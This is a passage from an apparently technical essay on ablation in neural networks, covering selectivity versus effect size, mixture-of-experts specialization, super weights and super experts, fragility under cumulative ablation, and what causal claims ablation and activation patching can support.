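Ablating the formal-reasoning neurons did the most damage, but the language neurons were about four times as selective. Ablating the physical-reasoning neurons did twice as much damage within their domain as ablating the social-reasoning neurons did within theirs, yet the two groups were almost equally selective. Effect size is therefore a poor guide to selectivity, even when every component tested is fairly specialized. Morcos and colleagues similarly found that a unit's preference for one class in an image classifier did not predict the damage from removing it.

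The drop outside the language domain is so small that a slight change in it would greatly change the ratio of 44.3. If that drop were one percentage point, the ratio would be about 20, but the order of the domains would stay the same.

The results also show a double dissociation. Ablating language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the models' reasoning mostly intact. Ablating physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences, so neither kind of task is simply more fragile than the other.

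Two features of the design make the contrast larger than it might otherwise be. First, the ablation inserted values from inputs with a different correct answer, which can push the model toward a wrong answer as well as remove information, though inserting zeros or averages gave a similar pattern. Second, some tasks within a domain are close variants. The nine arithmetic tasks include the same kinds of sum in digits and in words, so the neurons for one would naturally matter for the other. Shared vocabulary is a less likely explanation, because the study controlled for semantic similarity and because GPT-2, which can represent the words but not solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

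These results are consistent with Li and Subramani's. Both studies found that ablating small sets of neurons harms performance on some tasks much more than on others. Only Li and Subramani also ablated whole heads and MLP blocks, where most of the selectivity disappeared.

### Do experts specialize by subject?

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer sends each token to only a few experts, which makes the experts look specialized. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) note that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2024, also treated sensitivity to expert removal as a sign of specialization. Wang and colleagues doubt that the experts' specialties match subjects a person would recognize. A router multiplies the token's internal state by a matrix, so tokens with similar states go to similar experts. The experts therefore divide up the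 model's representation space, whose regions need not correspond to subjects such as medicine or law.

One study ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different writers shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more than the overlap between one writer's solutions to different problems. The writer therefore affected the choice of experts about as much as the problem did.

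They also ablated experts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, keeping the 12 of 32 experts most used on a single handwritten paragraph and removing the other 20. Doing this in up to two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, whatever the topic. The loss rose substantially when the text also included answers written by a model. The removed experts were therefore selective for answers over prompts. A comparison between topics that used only prompts would have missed this and made the experts look dispensable.

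Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that each expert has many small, unrelated specialties. For each expert in one layer, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. Each expert's latents fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with one group if each expert covered a single subject and about 16.6 if the latents were assigned at random. The experts therefore have some thematic unity, though not much.

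Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce this arrangement. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so an expert can handle several of them with little interference. Training also usually penalizes uneven use of the experts. If a batch contains only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to balance the load.

Their evidence is about when the router selects an expert, and they did not measure what the expert contributes. But if they are right, the selectivity ratio depends on how finely a researcher divides the tasks. Suppose an expert handles drug names in medical text, case citations in legal text and closing brackets in code. If each makes up 2% of the tokens in its corpus and removing the expert raises the loss by 2 nats on each of those tokens, Δ is 0.04 nats on all three corpora and selectivity by subject is 1. Δ on drug names alone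 is 2 nats, so the expert is highly specialized in a way that comparing whole subjects can't detect.

Some experts have a single recognizable topic, at least in a small model built to encourage this. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction back. Ternovtsii and Bilak decoded each expert's output direction into the words it promotes. They judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists, such as one for European capitals, and 65% to be moderately mixed.

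On prompts chosen to suit the category, blocking an expert for time words lowered the probability of those words by 33.7%, and blocking an expert for place words lowered the probability of those words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because at most about 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts process a given token, so a random expert is almost never active. Blocking another expert that was active on the same prompt would have been a better comparison.

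Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" barely changed the loss either, even on prompts from their own categories. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the router rarely chose them for those prompts. Both experts had clear specialties according to their output directions but little effect on loss, the opposite of DeepSeekMoE's shared expert.

### Another measure of head specialization

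The *refined local learning coefficient* measures how precisely a component's weights have to be set. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) compared it with ablation in a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks.

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many settings of the weights work equally well. Take all the settings near the trained weights whose loss is within some tolerance *t* of the trained loss, and call their volume V(t). For small tolerances, the coefficient λ describes how quickly this volume shrinks:

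V(t/2) ≈ V(t) / 2^λ

If λ is 10, halving the tolerance reduces the volume about a thousandfold, so the weights need precise values. If λ is low, many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. In the refined version, only one component's weights vary, and the researcher chooses the data used to measure the loss.

The estimate has a close connection to Δ. An algorithm makes many random changes to the head's weights, favoring those that keep the loss low and stay close to the trained values. Then

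estimated λ = nβ × (average loss after the changes − original loss)

where *n* is the sample size and β controls how strongly the algorithm favors low loss. With the study's setting of nβ = 30, an average increase of 0.2 nats gives an estimate of 6. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues themselves describe the coefficient as a kind of ablation that disturbs weights instead of replacing activity. They don't guarantee the estimated values but expect the order of the heads to be right.

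The coefficient measured on general text also fails to identify what a head specializes in. The model had two induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text, and their coefficients were nearly identical at the end of training. On code, one head's coefficient was much higher. The researchers predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code, and tested this with ablation. Removing it raised loss most on tokens in passages with more punctuation and special characters than the passages most affected by removing the other head. The coefficient distinguished the two heads only when the researchers measured it on different data, just as Δ requires a comparison across tasks.

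Ablation and the coefficient mostly agreed on how the heads differ. The researchers tracked the effects of zero, mean and resample ablation throughout training, and by the end resample ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the coefficient did. Ablation singled out one first-layer head that attended mainly to spaces for much of training, while the coefficient better reflected the ordinary role that head had by the end. The coefficient also distinguished one of the induction heads more clearly than ablation did. Ablation generally takes less compute.

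Heads with high coefficients tended to have memorized many common token sequences, while those with low coefficients tended to follow one simple rule, such as continuing a repeated sequence or closing a bracket. Since the order of heads under resample ablation was similar, ablating heads with many small functions probably increased loss more in this model than ablating heads with one well-defined function. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a larger Δ meant more specialization, though the evidence comes from one very small model.

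### Double dissociation without modules

Even a genuine double dissociation may not reveal how a system divides its work. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged the assumption that selective impairments reveal mental modules, each dedicated to one function. It used a neural network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage in another place did the opposite. Neuropsychologists had seen both patterns in patients. Yet the network had no module for either kind of word, and all of it took part in reading both.

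The two kinds of word differed in how much they depended on each part of the network. Concrete words had richer meanings in the network, so they relied more on the connections that turned a rough first guess into a precise meaning. The lesions revealed a real difference in function, but it would have been wrong to call those connections "the part for concrete words". Other modelers have argued that valid double dissociations do not arise in networks whose processing is fully distributed, so Plaut's result doesn't mean that any network will produce one. Chater, a cognitive scientist who has modeled reading disorders, concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for discovering cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits and together with other evidence.

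The same problem appears in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, which engineers understand completely. The transistors whose removal did the most damage, stopping all three games, were not selective at all. A transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* and another whose removal stops only *Space Invaders* would form a perfect double dissociation, with an infinite selectivity ratio in both directions, even though such transistors only help with operations like addition.

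Jonas and Kording attribute the misleading result partly to the choice of tasks, since each game uses many operations. They think lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. For a language model, this means comparing tasks that differ in one operation, such as copying a name and choosing between two names, instead of comparing code with prose. It also means testing the proposed specialty on tasks that weren't used to find it. Jonas and Kording doubt that the transistors that only one game seemed to need would pass such a test, because a new game might need the same adder.

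## Does a larger loss increase mean that the model is more fragile?

A model is fragile if it breaks easily when small parts are removed. A single large Δ is poor evidence of fragility, because removing almost any other component might do the same model little damage.

Researchers can measure fragility with a cumulative ablation curve. They remove components one after another in random order, record the performance after each removal, and average the curves from several orders. The area under the curve is smaller for a more fragile model. They can also ablate every component separately and look at the spread of the effects. The median Δ is the loss increase from ablating a typical component, and the maximum is the largest increase from ablating any single component.

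The effects of ablating single components and the average effect of ablating random groups can disagree about how fragile a model is. Suppose two models have 100 components each, and the effects of ablation add up. In the first model, every component has a Δ of 0.02 nats. In the second, one component has a Δ of 2 nats and the rest have a Δ of zero. Removing ten random components always raises the first model's loss by 0.2 nats. It raises the second model's loss by 2 nats in one trial out of ten and has no effect in the others, so the average increase is also 0.2 nats. The averaged curves are identical, but only the second model has a single point of failure. Single-component effects can also miss fragility when components are redundant, because removing several together can raise the loss even if removing any one alone has no effect.

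### Networks that memorize

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used cumulative ablation to compare image classifiers that had memorized their training data with classifiers that had learned patterns that generalize. They shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a network could learn the shuffled ones only by memorizing them. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They then set more and more units to zero, in ten random orders, and measured accuracy on the training images, because random labels for new images can't be predicted.

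Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as randomly chosen units were ablated, although the curves did not always follow the exact share of shuffled labels. These networks also tolerated less random noise added to all their units. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to damage something the network uses. They call the result "reliance on single directions", but ablating random units measures how fragile the network is, not how much it relies on any particular unit.

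The pattern also appeared in networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in initialization, example order and learning rate. The five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across another 192 networks, trained with 96 combinations of settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

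That is a strong correlation, but it doesn't show that fragility causes poor generalization. Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate to get networks that generalized differently, and the learning rate may affect fragility independently of generalization. The correlation may also not hold across models of different sizes. Larger Pythia models predict text better than smaller ones, yet they repaired less of the damage when researchers ablated their retrieval heads.

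Morcos and colleagues also trained digit classifiers with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, some on correct labels and others on random ones. Removing units up to the fraction dropped in training barely affected accuracy in either group. Beyond that fraction, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. The researchers' explanation is that a memorizing network can withstand dropout by storing a few copies of what it has memorized, and that dropout doesn't push it to store more copies than that requires.

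Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of examples, had a clearer effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently more robust to ablation than those trained without it.

### Selective units and their critics

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs most. If *m* is a unit's average activity on its favorite class and *r* its average activity on the other classes,

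class selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit's selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. More selective units did not consistently cause larger increases in test loss when ablated. The rank correlation between selectivity and loss increase was 0.095 in the digit classifier and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where ablating more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Batch normalization also lowered selectivity while making networks more robust, so Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might be harmful.

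Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average performance was the wrong measure of a selective unit's effect. They removed single units from AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing any single unit in the three layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. For more than half of the units in the last of those layers, however, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points, and the largest drop was 50 points.

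Taking the largest drop among 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some classes will do worse by chance. But chance would produce gains as readily as losses, and the largest gains were slight. The classes that did worse also matched what the units responded to. For example, removing a waterfall unit hurt performance on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Removing more selective units did less damage overall but more to the worst-affected class, so a network can be robust on average and still be fragile for one class.

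Zhou and colleagues also ran cumulative ablations, but chose each unit to lower accuracy on one class as much as possible. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the target class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. A curve from random removals can therefore look flat even when removing a few selected units would greatly reduce accuracy on a class.

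Amjad and colleagues found another reason for the missing correlation. In their small classifiers, later layers had more selective neurons but also more redundancy, while neurons in early layers were less selective but the rest of the network depended on them. When they pooled the layers, removing neurons with little information about the class often did more harm than removing random ones, but within a single layer, removing the most informative neurons usually did the most harm. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The paradox may not fully explain the missing correlation, since the pattern was less clear in networks with batch normalization, and Morcos and colleagues found no relation within later layers either.

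Ablation can't settle whether a network needs selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it. A network trained differently might do just as well without such units. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they therefore trained networks with an extra term in the objective that rewarded or penalized selectivity. In one CIFAR-10 network, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 didn't lower test accuracy, and almost eliminating it lowered accuracy by about 2%. In another network, trained on a harder dataset, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every case. These results are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues, because a trained network may depend on its bed unit even if another network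 could recognize bedrooms without one.

### Repeated data and the cost of removing an expert

The question has come up again with mixture-of-experts models. Developers are running short of new text, so they often train on the same text several times. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this repetition affects models with different numbers of experts. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were unique. At a repetition rate of 32, for example, a model trained 32 times on 1/32 as much text.

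They then measured each expert's "knockout cost", which is how much the loss on 16,384 tokens of held-out web text rose when they set the expert's weights to zero and left the router alone. They took the median over all experts in all layers. In models that use about 80 million parameters per token, going from no repetition to a rate of 32 multiplied this median by 1.1 with 16 experts and by 2.3 with 128.

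Repetition also made the models overfit. In a model of the same size with 64 experts, the training loss fell from 4.26 to 3.17 nats, while the average loss on 11 held-out collections rose from 4.46 to 6.32. In a comparable model without experts, the held-out loss rose only from 4.81 to 5.48.

Jha and colleagues read the higher knockout cost as a sign that experts had become more specialized and less redundant, and they propose that such over-specialization contributes to the overfitting. Dai and colleagues had counted the same kind of sensitivity in DeepSeekMoE's favor. Whether a larger Δ is good or bad evidently depends on what caused it, and the median cost alone can't tell us. Here are three made-up ways in which repetition could multiply the average knockout cost of a typical expert by 2.3:

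| | Cost on code (nats) | Cost on each of three other kinds of text | Average cost | Damage from a scrambled shift of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repetition | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| The expert becomes a specialist in code | 0.080 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| The expert loses its substitutes | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| The whole model becomes more fragile | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

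Measuring the effect of knockouts separately for each kind of text, as Zhou and colleagues did for classes of image, would show whether the experts had become more specialized. Jha and colleagues already evaluate their models on code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, so this test would need no new training. If the effect grew evenly across kinds of text, a size-matched null could help distinguish a lack of substitutes from greater fragility. It would also help to compare the effect on repeated training passages with the effect on new text, because an expert that had memorized passages should matter more for those passages.

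In the same paper, knocking out an expert increased the loss more in models with fewer experts, yet those models overfit less, so the increase is a poor gauge of overfitting on its own. The larger increase is probably due in part to how often the router uses each expert. With four experts active per token, an average expert processes a quarter of the tokens if there are 16 experts and about 3% if there are 128. Even if removing an expert raised the loss on each token it normally processes by the same amount in both models, the average Δ would be eight times larger in the model with 16 experts.

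Dropout reduced overfitting in these models, and it also lowered the median loss increase from removing an expert at every repetition rate. Jha and colleagues suggest that dropout works by preventing dependence on any single expert. This is plausible, but dropout trains a model to cope with missing activity, so we would expect a smaller loss increase even if the experts were just as specialized as before. A smaller increase also doesn't always accompany better predictions, since strong dropout made the held-out loss worse when there was little or no repetition. Removing many experts at once would be a more demanding test, because the digit classifiers looked robust until Morcos and colleagues removed more units than dropout had removed during training.

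### One weight, or three experts

Some language models depend heavily on a single weight, which a random ablation would almost never hit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing one such weight can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude, which is a loss increase of about 6.9 nats, and reduce benchmark accuracy to the level of guessing. These "super weights" are smaller than the components discussed so far, since each one only carries one MLP neuron's activity into one channel of the residual stream.

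According to Apple researchers, the super weight creates a huge activation that persists in the same place through later layers, whatever the prompt. Among other effects, the super weight lowers the probability of stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". Removing it makes stopwords far more likely and meaningful words less likely, so the damage doesn't come from losing knowledge of a particular subject. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does little harm.

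Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) checked whether the same super weights stand out on different inputs in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the same nine weights were among those producing the largest activations on all 1,000 passages they tested. Zeroing the super weights listed by Yu and colleagues multiplied the model's perplexity by 3,663, which is a loss increase of 8.2 nats.

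Subramanian and colleagues also found that zeroing candidate weights had no measurable effect in five other models, and they conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose those candidates by size alone, and the original work had already shown that most very large weights are dispensable, so the five models may have super weights that this search missed.

They also tried training only the largest weights in the OLMo models. When they trained 4,096 of these weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on a set of science questions fell to about 26%, close to guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix gave 64%, slightly better than the original model. The weights whose removal does the most damage may be places where almost any change is harmful, so they are not necessarily good places to store new knowledge.

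Mixture-of-experts models can have a similar weak point. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86, which is a loss increase of 1.93 nats. When they removed three random experts instead, perplexity was 8.71, or 8.70 if the experts came from the same layers as the original three. The damage therefore can't be explained by depth or the number of experts removed.

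These "super experts" produce extreme activations, mainly on the first token of a text. Later tokens attend heavily to that token, which researchers call an attention sink. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, attention to the first token fell by about 90% in most layers. The router may send few tokens to a super expert, but removing that expert affects every token that attends to the first one. The super experts were the same on web text, mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions, and they remained the same after the base model was trained into an assistant.

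In these models, then, a very large Δ is evidence that the model depends heavily on a few components, not that those components hold specialized knowledge. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, narrowed the dependence further by showing that removing single weights inside the three super experts broke Qwen3's output. Three other mixture-of-experts models still wrote coherent text after Wesel zeroed candidate weights in them. Wesel suggests that how Qwen3 balances load lets its experts specialize more, which makes some of them critical, but has not tested this. It is doubtful that specialization by subject is the cause, because removing super experts has broad effects.

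Super experts are easy to miss with the usual measures of fragility. They hardly affect a median taken over thousands of experts. If a researcher removed 1% of Qwen3's experts at random, the chance of removing at least one of its three super experts would be about 3%, so a few random trials would probably make the model look robust.

Calling Mixtral 8x7B as a whole robust or fragile would hide how much the effect of removing experts depends on which ones are removed. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) removed the two least important of the eight experts in each layer, 64 in total, and average accuracy fell by about 2.9 points. When Su and colleagues removed Mixtral's one super expert, average accuracy on a similar set of benchmarks fell by 18.5 points.

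### Does ablation predict failures in use?

People who use a model won't delete its attention sinks, so fragility under ablation matters in practice only if it helps predict what happens when a developer compresses the model or users give it unfamiliar inputs.

The best evidence concerns quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. The simplest method rounds each number to the nearest point on a grid, and one huge number can make the grid so coarse that the others lose most of their precision. Yu and colleagues found that keeping the super weight at high precision while clipping other large weights let this method work on much larger blocks of weights than before. Preserving the huge activations also made it competitive with more sophisticated methods. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, kept a few critical parameters at high precision and stored the rest in very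 few bits. Their 3-bit version of the chat model Vicuna-1.5 was competitive with the 16-bit original.

So engineers can use large effects to decide which parts of a model to protect, but these effects are less useful for predicting how much damage compression will do. Under the quadratic approximation, a rounding error equal to 10% of a weight does 1% as much damage as setting that weight to zero. The approximation is doubtful for super weights, but zeroing them is still a much larger change than rounding them. These studies also don't test whether the models most sensitive to ablation degrade most under quantization.

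The loss increase can also understate failures. Su and colleagues tested four models on benchmarks suited to each, with these results when they removed the super experts:

| Model | Super experts removed | Δ (nats) | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 | 1.93 | 70.2% → 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 0.53 | 60.3% → 43.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 0.48 | 67.8% → 49.4% |
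| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 0.44 | 75.6% → 1.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest loss increase and by far the largest fall in accuracy. The main reason is probably that its benchmarks required long chains of reasoning, while the other models were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. Results from Qwen3 support this explanation, because the same ablation lowered its accuracy from 69.4% to 4.0% when it reasoned at length on difficult problems. On one mathematics benchmark, nearly every answer became repetitive and ran to the length limit. Loss on existing text doesn't capture this kind of failure well, because the model predicts each token from correct preceding text, whereas in use it has to continue from its own mistakes.

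There is less evidence about shifted data, meaning inputs that differ from the training data. Morcos and colleagues tested generalization only on new images of the same kind and left other kinds to future work. Leavitt and Morcos report that networks trained to be less class-selective coped better with naturalistic corruptions of their input images. This hints at a link between sensitivity to ablation and robustness to shifted data, because batch normalization lowered both selectivity and sensitivity to ablation. However, selectivity and fragility are different properties.

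A direct test would compare models that have the same loss on ordinary text but different cumulative ablation curves. If the models that were more fragile under ablation also degraded more on unfamiliar text or after quantization, the curves would provide information that ordinary test loss doesn't. The test would need targeted removals as well as random ones, because random removals could miss a super weight and make a fragile model look robust.

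## Which causal claims does an ablation support?

Suppose a researcher replaces one attention head's output with its average on 1,000 indirect object sentences, and the loss rises by 0.2 nats. This result describes one trained network, one set of sentences and one replacement value. The claim "the model relies on this head to pick the right name" goes further and needs at least four more steps:

1. The right name depends on the head's normal output, and the researcher can say whether that output is necessary, sufficient or both.
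2. The damage comes from losing what the head conveys about the names, and not from something else that the replacement changed.
3. The result holds for the particular sentence, or the wider range of text, that the claim is about.
4. The intact model uses the head in this way when nobody intervenes.

People often go further and claim that the head is part of *the* mechanism for the task, and that any good model would need something like it.

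### Removing, restoring and isolating

Removing a component's activity tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. Take a prompt that the model answers correctly and a corrupted copy that it gets wrong. For a component C,

necessity effect = loss(normal run with C's corrupted activity) − loss(normal run)

sufficiency effect = loss(corrupted run) − loss(corrupted run with C's normal activity)

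Heimersheim and Nanda give an example where the two tests find different components. One head reads the word "Nobel" and passes a signal to a neuron, which also receives the word "Peace" directly. Corrupting the head, the neuron or the words breaks the behavior, so all are necessary. Only the neuron is sufficient, because restoring the head alone leaves the neuron without "Peace". A search by restoration would therefore miss most of this circuit.

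The neuron is sufficient only because the later layers still work. A stricter test ablates everything except the set of components being tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed that conclusions can also change with how the researcher corrupts the prompt and measures success.

"Necessary" can also describe the intervention instead of the component. The company Goodfire reported that Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in such a group a researcher has to change. In three smaller models, he picked 12 neurons for each two-step question and set them to the activity they had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). Changing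 all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This resembles an AND circuit more than an OR circuit, because the model needs both subsets to keep the right answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's margin for the right answer was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, but the pattern makes sense, since a small change in the logits can reverse a narrow preference. A changed answer is therefore evidence about the margin as well as the neurons.

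### Is an ablation a clean intervention?

The philosopher James Woodward set out conditions that a manipulation of X must meet to show that X causes Y. Put simply, the manipulation must change X, override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and have no connection with Y's other causes.

If X is the head's output vector, an ablation meets the first three conditions because the software overwrites only that vector. But the claim is usually about information in the vector, such as which name occurs twice. Replacing the vector may remove that information but also remove a constant that later layers depend on, or insert a false signal. The ablation then affects the loss by routes other than that information, which violates the third condition. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed".

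Replacing a component's output with a constant or a value from a random input meets the fourth condition, because the replacement is unrelated to what the other components convey about the current sentence. Counterfactual ablation does not meet it, because the edited sentence shares everything except the names with the original. This overlap is deliberate, and it narrows the causal claim to the names.

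Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks but did not carry the information a researcher would probably attribute to it. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals for each of ten countries. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its margin for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had no effect. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and the group had a similar effect on ten new questions. Yet replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activity typically varied by 0.12 between questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that they carried information about particular countries.

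### Average effects and claims about one input

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. For an attention head, they might be:

- **Association:** Is the head more active when the model gets the name right?
- **Intervention:** How much does the average loss change if we replace the head's output?
- **Counterfactual:** The model got this sentence right. Would it have got it wrong without the head?

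In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one. Engmann and colleagues tested a step from the first level to the second by asking whether routing statistics predict the damage from removing an expert. A step from the second to the third can fail because the average effect may come entirely from a few positions, so it doesn't show that the model used the head on a given sentence.

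Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest counterfactual claims. A doctor can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but a researcher can run the same sentence through a network with and without an ablation. If the weights are fixed and the computation has no randomness, comparing the two runs shows whether replacing a particular head's output with a particular vector would have changed the prediction for that sentence.

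Two harder problems remain. First, the researcher has to specify what stays fixed, for example whether later components may respond, as Joshi and colleagues rightly insist. Second, many counterfactual claims are about concepts. To find out what the model would have answered if it had not detected that "John" occurs twice, a researcher has to know which change in activity removes that information and nothing else.

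Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They judged a claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", but they acknowledge that these verbs may only reflect the field's habits of speech.

Claims about a whole task raise a similar problem, because a task can have many variants. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took 136 pairs of variants, each pair from a single task, and searched for a circuit on each variant separately. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. The groups Yavuz found for two-step questions had similar effects when he rephrased a question but much weaker effects on other questions. "The model relies on C for indirect objects" may therefore be true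 only of the sentence templates in the test.

### Changing an answer through a path the model doesn't use

Researchers often check a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place. This assumes that if the model relies on a layer for a fact, that layer should be a good place to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could state correctly.

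Hase and colleagues located each fact by causal tracing, a restoration test that adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in" so that the model no longer predicts the right answer. The test then restores the normal activity of a few neighboring MLP layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Next, they used an editing method called ROME, which changes one matrix in one MLP block to make the model give a chosen false answer.

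At layer 6, the method's default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score is 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Setting activity to zero instead of restoring it also failed to predict editing success.

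Tracing shows which activity carries a fact in the intact model. A successful edit shows that a researcher can change the model's answer from one layer, but the edit may work by overriding what other layers supply. It is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on that layer before the edit.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way to change an answer through a place that doesn't normally supply it. They patch a single direction in a component's activity, which means replacing the activity along that direction with its value on another input and leaving the rest alone. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. It has three hidden units with values (*x*, 0, *x*), and

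output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the input. If we run the network on an input of 1 and patch the direction halfway between the first two units, using its value on an input of 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the unit that normally carries the input is still at 1. This happens because the first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and patching along the shared direction turns that difference into a change in the second unit, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected and the second's dormant.

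They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in an MLP block that contributes little to the indirect object task. A method called distributed alignment search, or DAS, trained a direction so that patching it would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. A positive percentage means that the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

| Activity patched | Reduction in the logit difference between the names |
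|---|---|
| All of the MLP block's hidden activity | −8% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

By contrast, patching a direction that DAS found in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and removing the part of the direction that has no direct effect on the next step of the computation lowered this reduction only to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore think the model really uses that direction.

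#### The reply, and a newer explanation

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third unit in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the input, also has a disconnected part. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so activity along (0, −1, 2) doesn't change the output. If a researcher removes that part from the third unit's direction and patches what remains, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so this test would make the third unit look like an illusion too.

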